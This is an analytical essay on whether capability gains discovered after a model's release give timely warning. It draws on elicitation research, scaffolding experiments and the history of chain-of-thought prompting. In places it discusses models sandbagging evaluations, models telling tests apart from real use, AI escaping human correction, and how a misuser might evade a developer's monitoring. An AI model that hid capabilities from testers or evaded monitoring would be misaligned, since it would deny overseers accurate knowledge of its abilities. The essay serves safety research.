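# Warning signals from capabilities discovered after an AI model is released

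## The argument that gains after release give warning

Training a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a long computation that sets the billions of numbers, called weights, on which the model's answers depend. The developer then tests the model, decides whether it is safe enough, and releases it. The weights mostly stay the same after release, but users and engineers keep finding ways to get the model to do more, sometimes for years. If one of those discoveries makes the model dangerous, the developer's tests before release will have missed it.

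Some researchers still find this pattern reassuring because they think the discoveries tend to come one at a time and in public. That would give companies and governments a series of warning signals. A warning signal is an observation, made by someone able to act on it, that a dangerous capability is near or present.

### How a finished model becomes more capable

Researchers use the word "elicitation" for getting a trained model to show what it can do. The easiest method is to improve the prompt, which is the text a user types in. Adding a few worked examples, or asking for the reasoning before the answer, can make a model succeed at a task it had failed, without changing its weights. A user can also give the model tools. The model writes a request, such as to run code or search the web, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input.

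Engineers also build scaffolds, software that lets a model act in steps, use tools, keep notes and check its work. People usually call a model inside a scaffold an agent. They can also give the model more test-time compute, which is the computing power it uses while working on a task rather than during training. The model can then reason for longer, or make a hundred attempts from which a program keeps the one that works. Testers commonly express test-time compute as a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Someone can also fine-tune the model, which means slightly adjusting its weights by training it further on a modest set of examples, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training run.

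Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, sort such methods by what they leave fixed. Adding more search while keeping the same model and scaffold only explores more of what the two could already reach. Retraining can raise the limit on what the model can do. Rewriting the scaffold is an intermediate case. Their example is a coding agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. The agent can then check repairs that it previously had no means of checking, even though its weights have not changed. They hypothesize that, in general, a new scaffold extends the reach of a frozen model. To test this, they propose an experiment that would hold the model fixed, add scaffold features one at a time, and count how many tasks become solvable at all within many tries. They did not run it, though other groups have measured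 what particular scaffolds add.

These gains matter more than they used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after the main training run and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Developers finish much of the post-training work before release, but customers can often buy more computing power afterward. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that gains after training scale much further with reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, because using more computing power on each answer is often enough to improve it.

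A model's elicitation gap is the difference between what it scored when tested and what it can do with better elicitation. A large gap that could close quickly once someone tries is called an overhang. Testers have strong methods for narrowing the gap. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a 2024 paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and the University of Cambridge, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues note that simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do. They trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skill without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough. That is encouraging, but the skill was already in the model and somebody could demonstrate it. The experiments don't show whether testers could bring out a capability that depends on a scaffold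 nobody has written yet.

### Why tests before release can miss a danger

During a training run, developers track the model's prediction errors and test saved copies of it. These measurements describe the model only under the prompts, tools and budgets of the time, so they cannot show the effect of a scaffold written months later.

So a model might pass a danger threshold when nobody is testing it. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. As Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues read the current frameworks, developers already test with good scaffolds, but they mostly schedule new tests around training events, such as the end of a training run or a jump in computing power. A better scaffold that appears between two such events does not trigger a new test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier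 Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer that prepares its test model with the tools and scaffolding "in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. That is a sensible standard, but it covers only what is available at the time of the test. The reviewers commended the developer for considering that AI systems which do AI research could produce unexpected gains after training, but wanted more detail on how it allows for those gains.

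A stronger version of the worry appears in *All of Alexandre Variengien's Comments + Replies*, a page of his remarks on the forum LessWrong. In a 2024 discussion, Variengien, a former intern at the AI company Conjecture, tried to state the best case the company could make against relying on tests. The case was that testers are bad at drawing out what models can do, that their results have wide error bars, and that an unforeseen prompting method might improve a model as much as several orders of magnitude more training compute would, which would make every earlier test result worthless. Variengien himself thought scaffold design was such a young field that sudden progress was possible. He also pointed out that decisions based on tests are hard to reverse. A company can stop a training run halfway more easily than it can withdraw a model already in use, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight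 model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

People disagree about how much a missed warning would matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who expect sufficiently capable AI to escape human control argue that the first such failure would be permanent, because the AI would be able to stop people from correcting it. On that view, a warning that arrives nine times in ten is not good enough. The same rate would be very good for a wave of fraud or a computer worm, where society takes the damage and adapts. People who disagree about the value of warning signals often have different failures in mind.

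The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. It also notes that tests often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice, so a tester who adds an allowance for later gains may be adding it to a figure that is already too high. But the report also says that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, which could hide a dangerous capability even from a careful tester.

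### The optimist's reply

Optimists can grant all of this about tests before release. They rely on what happens afterwards, and their case needs four premises:

1. Gains appear in public use before they appear in private, or at least as soon.
2. Each step is small.
3. Someone able to act on a gain notices it.
4. A response arrives before serious harm.

The argument requires the steps to be both small and public. If they are small, the public first sees a weak version of the dangerous capability, and several more steps have to follow before anyone can do much damage with it. If they are public, defenders learn of them about as early as attackers do. Small steps give no warning if nobody sees them, and a large step, even a public one, may do its damage before anyone has worked out what happened. No single author has made the whole argument in this form, but three people have argued for large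 parts of it.

#### Christiano's case for openness

In the summer of 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped to incubate the testing group ARC Evals, argued that people should share much more about what language-model agents can and cannot do. Agents barely worked at the time, and many people who worried about AI thought it wiser not to share anything that might improve them. Christiano wanted testers to publish their tasks, results and impressions of what agents were good and bad at. He even favored publishing small improvements in agent design when testers could not easily separate them from the results. He accepted that this might attract money and speed up AI development.

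Christiano's response to that cost is that improving agents early reduces overhang, the backlog of easy improvements that nobody has made yet. If companies spend billions on training larger models and only millions on agents, easy improvements to agents pile up like "dry tinder". When companies do invest in agents, those improvements all come at once, on top of a much stronger model. He guessed that one day of acceleration now, through better agents, would give back half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day later on, with powerful systems to study and far more people working on the risks, is worth about twice as much as a day now. On his central figures, the half day gained is therefore worth the day lost, and the trade breaks even. He called himself ambivalent about speeding up agents for its own sake and said he would hesitate to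 do it deliberately as a safety measure.

He decided in favor of sharing because it improves understanding of what models can do. A developer that underestimates its own models will spend too little on precautions, including security against theft. Governments react largely to capabilities they can see. Published results help outsiders most, since the people who build the models already have a sense of what they can do. He estimated that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from acceleration, but called that figure a wild guess.

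If Christiano is right about overhang, progress comes in small steps when people try hard and early. When many people work on a capability, they use up its easy gains one by one, whereas a single determined effort can produce a large gain in a capability nobody has tried to improve. Coding has already received a lot of effort. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026. Few people have a legitimate use for a skill such as planning an attack on a power grid, so it gets no comparable public effort, except where it overlaps with skills that do.

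Critics of public testing argue that it creates false confidence when testers do a poor job of eliciting a model's capabilities. They also argue that testers who do it well are publicly doing product development for everyone, including careless people. The overhang argument responds only to the second objection. A published test with weak elicitation could well leave people less alert than no test at all.

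#### Whether the steps must be small

The size of a step depends on the measure used. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. By this measure, a new scaffold that raises a model's time horizon from sixty minutes to seventy is a small step, but one that raises it to a week is a large step.

A simple piece of mathematics looks at first like independent support for small steps. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues consider an agent that revises its work in rounds, with a quality score that runs from 0 to 1. Call the starting score V₀ and the gain in round t ηₜ. Since the score cannot exceed 1,

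η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

and an endless series of positive gains with a finite total has to shrink toward zero. They saw that shape when they gave two Claude models up to four rounds on each of 55 real software faults. The average gain per round in the best score so far fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033 for the weaker model, and from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 for the stronger. Some of the fall may come from the design of the test, because solved tasks contribute zeros to the later averages and the tasks left over are the hard ones.

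The inequality limits the total gain but not the size of any single step. If a model starts with a score of 0.2, one new scaffold could add 0.7 and leave 0.1 for all later improvements combined, and the inequality would still hold. It also doesn't place the ceiling below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues reach a similar view about systems that rewrite their own scaffolds. They argue that if such rewriting can extend a model's reach, frozen weights guarantee an eventual ceiling but not steady behaviour on the way to it. The case for small steps rests on the history of actual gains and on Christiano's point about effort.

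#### Re-testing as public methods improve

Joshua Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Redwood Research, 2025) uses "elicitation" more strictly than most people do, to mean a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might perform a task in a given deployment. Where the danger is a human misuser, the developer gets this bound by hiring a red team to play the attacker and seeing how far it gets. The bound holds if the red team is at least as capable as the attackers it stands in for. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which has more people than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably more skill per person.

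Methods of fine-tuning and scaffolding keep improving after a red team finishes its tests, and no team can do the work of the whole machine-learning research community. Clymer suggests both forecasting these improvements and monitoring them. To monitor them, the developer divides the deployment into short intervals, treats the methods as fixed within each one, and repeats the tests as public methods advance. The red team can read the same published research as a lone attacker, so it stays ahead. If a new round of tests shows that a capability has become dangerous, the developer can respond, for instance by restricting access.

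All this depends on the model staying secure on the developer's own servers, since nothing the developer does later can affect a stolen copy. The comparison with attackers holds only for people who rely on published methods and have fewer resources than the red team. A state hacking unit with its own unpublished scaffold meets neither condition. If Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues are right that developers mostly re-test after training events, current practice falls short of the schedule that Clymer describes.

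#### Whether a misuser would get caught

Re-testing does not cover someone who discovers a capability privately. Fabien Roger, one of the researchers behind the password experiments, addressed this case in a reply to Variengien in the 2024 discussion. He described a baseline that testers can already reach. An expert in the dangerous subject and an expert in language models write a set of step-by-step solutions, with tools, and fine-tune the model on them. They then let the model make several attempts at each task, and the company separately checks what its customers use the model for. Roger argued that to do much better than this with a closed model, one that runs only on the company's servers, a misuser would have to find something the professionals had missed. That would take a great many tries, all passing through the company's systems, so the misuser would probably get caught.

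This argument is good, partly because it does not require anyone to publish anything. But it came without numbers, and they matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that each suspicious attempt independently has a 1% chance of drawing the company's attention. After 300 attempts, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, the chance of detection falls to about 26%.

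A misuser can also practise on tasks that look harmless. Someone who wants a better scaffold for breaking into computers might develop nearly all of it on ordinary programming tasks and turn to real targets only at the end. If only ten attempts look suspicious and each has a 1% chance of being detected, the overall chance of detection is about 10%. The misuser could also practise on an open-weight model at home, where the company would see none of it. Roger's argument looks strongest for skills that people can only practise on dangerous material, and much weaker for general-purpose scaffolds.

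Roger considered two other ways the baseline might fail. First, better scaffolds might give open-weight models abilities beyond those that tests had found in closed ones. He doubted this because he did not expect anyone to beat the baseline by more than closed models' lead at the time, though he granted that it would start to become a problem if the best models were open. Second, a model might underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, but find ways to bring out its own dangerous abilities in use. He thought this unlikely for models that had mostly learned to predict the next word, a description that fits today's reasoning models less well than it fit the models of 2024.

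One participant in the exchange expected progress in elicitation to slow fast enough for a large safety margin to cover any remaining gains, but was unsure. A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between a tested capability and a danger threshold to allow for later gains. To set one, a developer has to estimate how much elicitation will improve, and Variengien's doubt was about that estimate.

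### The timing condition

Even if somebody notices, the response has to come soon enough, and that is a matter of comparing durations. Let N be the time from the first public sign of a dangerous capability until someone able to act notices it. Let R be the response time, from noticing a warning signal to having a working countermeasure in place. Let H be the time from the first public sign to the first serious harm. Gradual discovery protects people only if

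N + R < H

and the time to spare is H − N − R.

In an invented case, a new scaffold that lets a released model do something dangerous appears in public on day 0. The developer notices on day 30 (N = 30) and has a countermeasure working 60 days later, on day 90 (R = 60). The first serious harm would have come on day 120 (H = 120), which leaves 30 days to spare.

Now suppose that a private user found the same scaffold and started using it 60 days before the public did. If serious harm still comes 120 days after first use, it happens on day 60, 30 days before the countermeasure is working. Nothing that the public or the developer can see has changed. Noticing faster would not be enough on its own, because a developer that noticed on day 0 would still not have a working countermeasure until day 60, the day of the harm.

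In a third version, the discovery is public from the start, but the gain is a sudden jump. Someone uses it to do serious harm on day 10, before the developer has noticed the gain.

| Invented case | Noticed | Countermeasure works | First serious harm | Days to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public discovery, small steps | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 120 | 30 |
| Private user starts 60 days earlier | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 60 | −30 |
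| Sudden jump | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 10 | −80 |

Clymer's re-testing affects N, and the size of the effect depends on the interval between tests. A developer that re-tests every 90 days can miss a new scaffold for up to 90 days. Adding the 60 days of response time brings the total to 150 days, which is 30 more than even the favourable case allows. Monthly tests would cut the total to about 90 days, which is within the limit.

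No testing schedule helps with the sudden jump, because the response time alone is six times longer than the time available. The developer would have had to start work on the countermeasure more than 80 days sooner than it did, and more than 50 days before any public sign. A safety margin allows for this by committing the developer to act before the tested capability reaches the threshold. Acting that early carries its own risk, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which measures taken ahead of the evidence may turn out useless or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed.

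## Step-by-step reasoning: from a user trick in 2020 to trained reasoning models

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020 and gave a limited number of testers access. Others used it through AI Dungeon, an online text-adventure game whose paid version ran on GPT-3. Within about two months of the release, users had noticed that the model solved more problems when they got it to work in steps. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length without a user asking. Those four years are a good test of the optimist's case because the warning sign was public almost from the start.

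### What users found in 2020

Some of the earliest examples come from 4chan, an anonymous message board where AI Dungeon players shared what the game had written. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a reading list on the website of the writer Gwern, includes a 2020 thread in which players got GPT-3 to reason by talking to a character called the Wise Wolf Holo. It also lists two posts from 17 July 2020 by the Twitter user kleptid, the earliest examples on the list with an exact date. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, an early paper on how to write prompts, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell (2021) credited kleptid with dialogues that led GPT-3 to break maths problems into steps, and called the results impressive.

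Zachary Robertson described a similar experiment in more detail in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020). He wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion: setting aside the first number, adding up the rest in the same way, and then adding the first number to that total. He talked the model through a plan, then ran two sessions, one to pick out the first item and one to keep a running total. This worked, but slowly. He had to ask for a fresh answer twice during a full run, and the model struggled with larger sums.

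One reader of Robertson's post tried his opening question, got a muddled reply and asked for a tutorial. Robertson answered that the reader might have given up too quickly, since a user could correct the model and teach it. Another reader suspected that people would mostly share examples in which the human's share of the work was hardest to see. That worry was fair, because Robertson had steered the model through every stage and readers couldn't tell from his post how much of the result to credit to GPT-3.

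In 2023, Christiano wrote that the technique had appeared several times independently in those two months, and that people inside OpenAI had discussed it before the company trained GPT-3. He does not say that they had measured how much it helped. He thought the technique failed to spread because it did not yet work very well and few people had access to the model.

Researchers had already trained models to write out steps for maths problems, beginning with Ling and colleagues in 2017. In 2020, users found that a model would do this when asked, with no extra training.

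### Why writing out the steps helps

*Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google, illustrates the effect with a child's arithmetic problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? A model that answered straight away gave 27. When the prompt led it to write out the steps, it worked out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is the right answer.

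A language model writes one token at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. If it answers at once, it has to do both the subtraction and the addition before it writes the first digit. If it first writes down the result of the subtraction, 3, it can read that number back and only has to add 6. A longer problem gets more steps, and so more computation.

Extra computation alone does not seem to explain why written steps help. Wei and colleagues compared several ways of prompting LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model scored 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote out steps first. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots instead of steps, which gave it extra tokens with no content, and 6.1% when it gave its reasoning after the answer. The last result suggests that the steps do more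 than help the model recall relevant knowledge.

Writing only an equation didn't help on GSM8K either, and LaMDA scored 5.4%. One problem described a table-tennis player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. When LaMDA could write only an equation, it applied the 25% to the minutes instead of the points. When it reasoned in words, it worked out 5 points for the second period and 9 in total. Perhaps the model needed ordinary language to keep track of what each number referred to.

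Researchers still disagree about how much a model's written steps determine its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a study in which models performed almost as well after researchers removed half the steps. Weiyan Shi, who co-wrote the study, warned that the steps may not be linked to the final output. This matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning, but less for judging what the model can do, since prompting for steps raised scores whatever the mechanism.

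### The papers of 2022

For their arithmetic tests, Wei and colleagues mostly put the same eight solved problems before each question. The examples gave only the answers in one condition and also gave the steps in the other. The researchers did not retrain any model, so the difference in results comes from the wording of the examples.

The first version of the paper, in January 2022, mainly covered LaMDA. Its score rose from 7.6% to 45.0% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step word problems, but only from about 6% to 15% on GSM8K. A later version added stronger models, whose GSM8K scores rose much further:

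| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (137 billion parameters) | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 (the later text-davinci-002) | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex | 19.7% | 63.1% |

The best earlier result was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that researchers had fine-tuned for these problems and paired with a second model to check its answers. PaLM beat that score with only eight examples in its prompt. A small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on problems from the same set, according to an OpenAI post.

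The technique did little for problems that needed only one step, where PaLM scored 94.1% either way. The results also depended on who wrote the prompt. On a task that asked whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or had not flipped it, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's. In a preliminary experiment, two of the researchers tried their best but could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items. With a third researcher's prompt, the model did the task perfectly. If the first two had been a company's safety testers, they would have reported that the model lacked the skill.

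Four months after the first version of that paper, Kojima, Gu and colleagues found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the examples were often unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then gave it back its own text with a second prompt asking for the final answer. They tried this on 12 sets of problems and a range of models. With text-davinci-002, the MultiArith score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% and the GSM8K score from 10.4% to 40.7%.

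Some of their other gains reflect the baseline more than reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when the researchers asked for the final answer with the words "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. The same change barely reduced the MultiArith gain. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, steps made the score slightly worse. Sprague and colleagues reached a similar view in a 2024 paper in the directory, whose title states that the technique helps mainly on maths and symbolic reasoning.

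Kojima and colleagues also compared different phrases on MultiArith. With a phrase from Reynolds and McDonell that asks the model to solve the problem by splitting it into steps, the model scored 72.2%, close to the best result. Reynolds and McDonell had published the phrase 15 months earlier but had not measured its effect across a set of problems.

### What GPT-3 could already do in 2020

Christiano's remark that the technique did not yet work very well can be checked, because Kojima and colleagues went back and tested the original GPT-3 alongside its successors. These are the MultiArith scores of the largest model in each series:

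| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples, answers only | Eight examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 3.3% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 47.8% | 14.0% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% | 33.7% | 93.0% |

Christiano was right if the standard is a useful product. With the simple phrase, the original GPT-3 still got four in five problems wrong, too many for anyone to rely on it for arithmetic. But the result looks much stronger as a warning signal. When the worked examples in its prompt included steps, the same model solved more than five times as many problems as when they gave only answers. That is an elicitation gap of 36 percentage points in a model that outsiders had been using since 2020.

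Anyone with full access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 could probably have found the gap between its step-by-step and direct answers. The MultiArith test set had been available since 2015, and the prompt needed only eight solved problems. This assumes that the model OpenAI served as GPT-3 in 2022 had not changed much since 2020. In 2020, people mostly shared individual conversations, which showed that the model could sometimes reason in steps, but not how often or how the results compared with direct answers.

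Wei and colleagues found that giving models examples with step-by-step reasoning hurt most of those below 10 billion parameters. A version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, for instance, fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K. The researchers also found that nobody could have predicted the technique's success in large models by extrapolating from small ones. A safety tester who tries new methods on a small model first, to save money, could easily discard a method that works on larger models.

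### From a prompt to a training method

A prompt can only draw on the reasoning habits a model picked up from its training text. Developers next used reinforcement learning to train models to reason well. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to produce text like the successful attempts. Over many problems, the model learns which kinds of reasoning tend to lead to a right answer.

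OpenAI developed o1-preview in private, but the Chinese company DeepSeek explained its method when it released the open-weight model R1 in January 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero without giving it any human-written reasoning to imitate. The training rewarded only the right format and correct answers, which software could check by comparing them with known answers or running code.

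Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, they started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. They had the resulting model generate many solutions, kept the best, and fine-tuned on those together with other kinds of writing, about 800,000 samples in all. A last round of reinforcement learning aimed to make the model more helpful, less harmful, and better at reasoning.

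It is unclear whether this kind of training creates a capability or uncovers one. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that it mostly strengthens behaviour already latent in the base model, the model produced by initial training on text. The evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand practice problems can raise maths scores far above what millions of worked solutions achieved, which would be odd if the model were learning mathematics from scratch. The article also gives the opposing view, that such training can teach new skills, and notes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. If the elicitation view is mostly right, earlier base models were already capable of much of what people saw in o1-preview, and the prompts of 2022 had brought out only part of it.

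OpenAI gave some outside evaluators access to o1-preview before its release, including Apollo Research and METR, the new name of ARC Evals. It published their findings at launch in the system card, a safety document. Most other researchers could study the model only once customers had it. The directory lists several of their studies from 2024. Valmeekam and colleagues measured o1's planning on a test called PlanBench. McCoy and colleagues looked for signs that a model built for reasoning still has the quirks of one trained to predict the next word, and Zhong and colleagues evaluated o1 more broadly. The public got no advance warning from this work, since even the early evaluators' findings came out only at launch.

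### How much warning the public had

Counting from kleptid's posts in July 2020, the delays were:

| Event | Date | Months since July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reynolds and McDonell describe the technique | February 2021 | 7 |
| Wei and colleagues measure it with worked examples | January 2022 | 18 |
| Kojima and colleagues measure it with a single phrase | May 2022 | 22 |
| OpenAI releases o1-preview | September 2024 | 50 |
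| DeepSeek releases R1 | January 2025 | 54 |

An optimist can point out that 50 months passed between the first dated posts and o1-preview, 32 of them after the first paper with systematic measurements. The early gains also grew in stages. On MultiArith, the phrase added about 16 points to the original GPT-3's score, 40 to text-davinci-001's and 61 to text-davinci-002's. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues published a method for training models on their own reasoning. A careful reader of these papers could have guessed that companies would try to train reasoning directly. Wei and colleagues also wrote that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

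But the gains look gradual only from one model to the next. For a person using text-davinci-002, adding five words to the prompt raised the share of problems solved from one in five to nearly four in five. If the skill had been dangerous, nobody could have noticed it at an intermediate stage without measuring the effect on older models, and no such measurement was published for a year and a half.

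That delay was much longer than the timing condition would usually allow. Grade-school arithmetic harms nobody, so there is no real date of first harm to compare it with, but in the favourable invented case, serious harm came 120 days after the first public sign. Here, about 550 days passed between kleptid's posts and the paper by Wei and colleagues before anyone could have begun work on a countermeasure. The posts were public throughout, but hardly anyone realised that a way of getting game characters to do sums was also a general method for making large models more capable. The story reached a mainstream audience only in 2026, when The Atlantic covered the 4chan players.

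The last stage, by contrast, drew plenty of attention but left little time. People noticed o1-preview immediately because OpenAI launched it as a product. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download. The directory also lists a project that offered to show people how to train their own o1-preview for $450. A government that had ignored the papers and waited for a finished reasoning model would have had four months when it needed to watch only a few companies.

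Users also probably couldn't stumble on the next method of this kind. The players of 2020 found step-by-step reasoning because they could produce it by typing and read the result on the screen. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. A developer has to build this technique into the model, so the developer's staff will see what it can do before any user does.

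## Agent scaffolds: how much capability they add to a fixed model

The next reasoning method may come from inside a company, but anyone who can program can build a scaffold around a model someone else trained. Scaffolds are therefore a fair test of the optimist's second premise, that each gain after release is small. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark doubted that anybody knew how much the model could do. He wrote that it had a "capability overhang" whose extent people would discover together over the coming years (quoted in Willison, 2023).

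### Converting gains into training compute

Later that year, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the known ways of improving a finished model and sorted them into five types: teaching it to use tools, changing the prompt, building a scaffold, generating many answers and choosing among them, and producing better data for fine-tuning.

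Gains from these methods are hard to compare. Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a programming test may represent very different amounts of progress. So the researchers converted each gain into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose developers used an amount of computing power C to train a model, and someone then improves it with, say, a tool. Let C′ be the training compute that an unimproved model would need to do equally well. Then

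compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Toolformer is a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. With these tools, it beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Toolformer's original training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, while GPT-3's took about 3.1 × 10²³. The estimated gain from the tools on these tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. On other question-answering tests the estimated gain was about 7 times, and on translation Toolformer showed no significant improvement, even though one of its tools was a translator.

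Most of the methods in the review had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Epoch AI, a research group that took part in the work, reported in a summary of the same title that some methods improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at under 1% of the cost. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text and then taking the most common of many answers gave a gain above 2,000 on two maths tests, though that fine-tuning cost about 10% as much as the original training.

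The closest case to a modern scaffold was LATS, which has a model write code, run it, comment on what went wrong and explore several approaches as branches of a tree. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had used ten times as much training compute, so the scaffold's benefit was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. LATS needed about 80 times the usual computing power for each problem, but no retraining. This is a large gain, though on only one test. GPT-4 was also working from an ordinary prompt with a few examples, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-3.5 with LATS could beat GPT-4 with the same scaffold.

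The estimates are also rough. The researchers took their numbers from other people's papers instead of running their own experiments. They found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in more recent models than in the original work. They also didn't know how far the gains from different methods add up. Two methods that each give a gain of a factor of 5 might together give 25, or little more than 5 if they correct the same mistakes. Researchers who later tried to turn the figures into a yearly rate of improvement concluded that the data were insufficient.

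Compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated when a scaffold makes a new kind of task possible. One team connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and got it to plan and carry out chemical syntheses. A language model alone can only produce text, so no amount of training compute (C′) would let it match the scaffolded system. Some of the capabilities that worry people most are of this kind. Davidson and colleagues recommended a "safety buffer".

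### METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024, METR published an experiment meant to estimate roughly how big that buffer should be. Using several versions of GPT-4, it compared how much capability OpenAI's further training had added with how much METR's own scaffolds could add on top.

The team built four scaffolds of increasing complexity, which roughly followed its progress over the previous year. The simplest let the model run commands and Python code. The next used OpenAI's chat format and its built-in way of calling tools. The third added tools for browsing, editing files, looking at images and structuring its reasoning. In the last, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which the team had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, picked the best one.

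The test consisted of 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 families. In some, the agent had to repair a faulty server or build a simple website. Others were programming puzzles, science questions that allowed web searches, or estimates of unknown quantities. Each attempt was limited to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

| GPT-4 version | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's further training | Simplest | 5% ± 2 |
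| June 2023 release | Simplest | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | Most complex | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's training therefore added about 25 points, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most complex scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, a difference that was not statistically significant and could plausibly have come from the choice of tasks. The scaffolds may still have helped, since the true gain could have been anywhere from about zero to 16 points if the two margins of error are independent.

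Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of the ReAct design, did noticeably worse than the simplest scaffold with the same model. A poorly designed scaffold can easily hide what a model can do, so testers who use a ready-made one risk underestimating the model.

METR listed reasons why its estimates might be wrong in either direction. It chose tasks partly because their difficulty would separate these agents, which could have exaggerated the differences. It also spent only a day or two improving the raw version of GPT-4, so the 5% was probably too low. But METR may have underestimated the possible gains, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through a limited service that OpenAI offered to customers, and it left out some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. The tasks were also not especially dangerous. OpenAI had probably already trained GPT-4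 on things closer to these tasks than to a dangerous skill, so a dangerous skill might have had more room for easy improvement.

The experiment is encouraging for the small-steps premise in one respect. The company's training produced the large step, and outsiders who started with the trained model found it hard to add another of that size. But the result comes from one small team working with 2023 models.

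### Commercial scaffolds against METR's own

By 2026, companies had put far more work into scaffolds. Anthropic sold Claude Code and OpenAI sold Codex, each built for programming and tuned to its maker's models. Critics reasonably asked whether METR was underestimating models by testing them in its own scaffolds rather than these. In February 2026 a METR researcher checked by measuring time horizons with both kinds of scaffold.

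For Anthropic's Opus 4.5, the researcher compared Claude Code with METR's own version of ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, reads the result and takes another. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the researcher compared Codex with Triframe, in which copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them before the software carries one out. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

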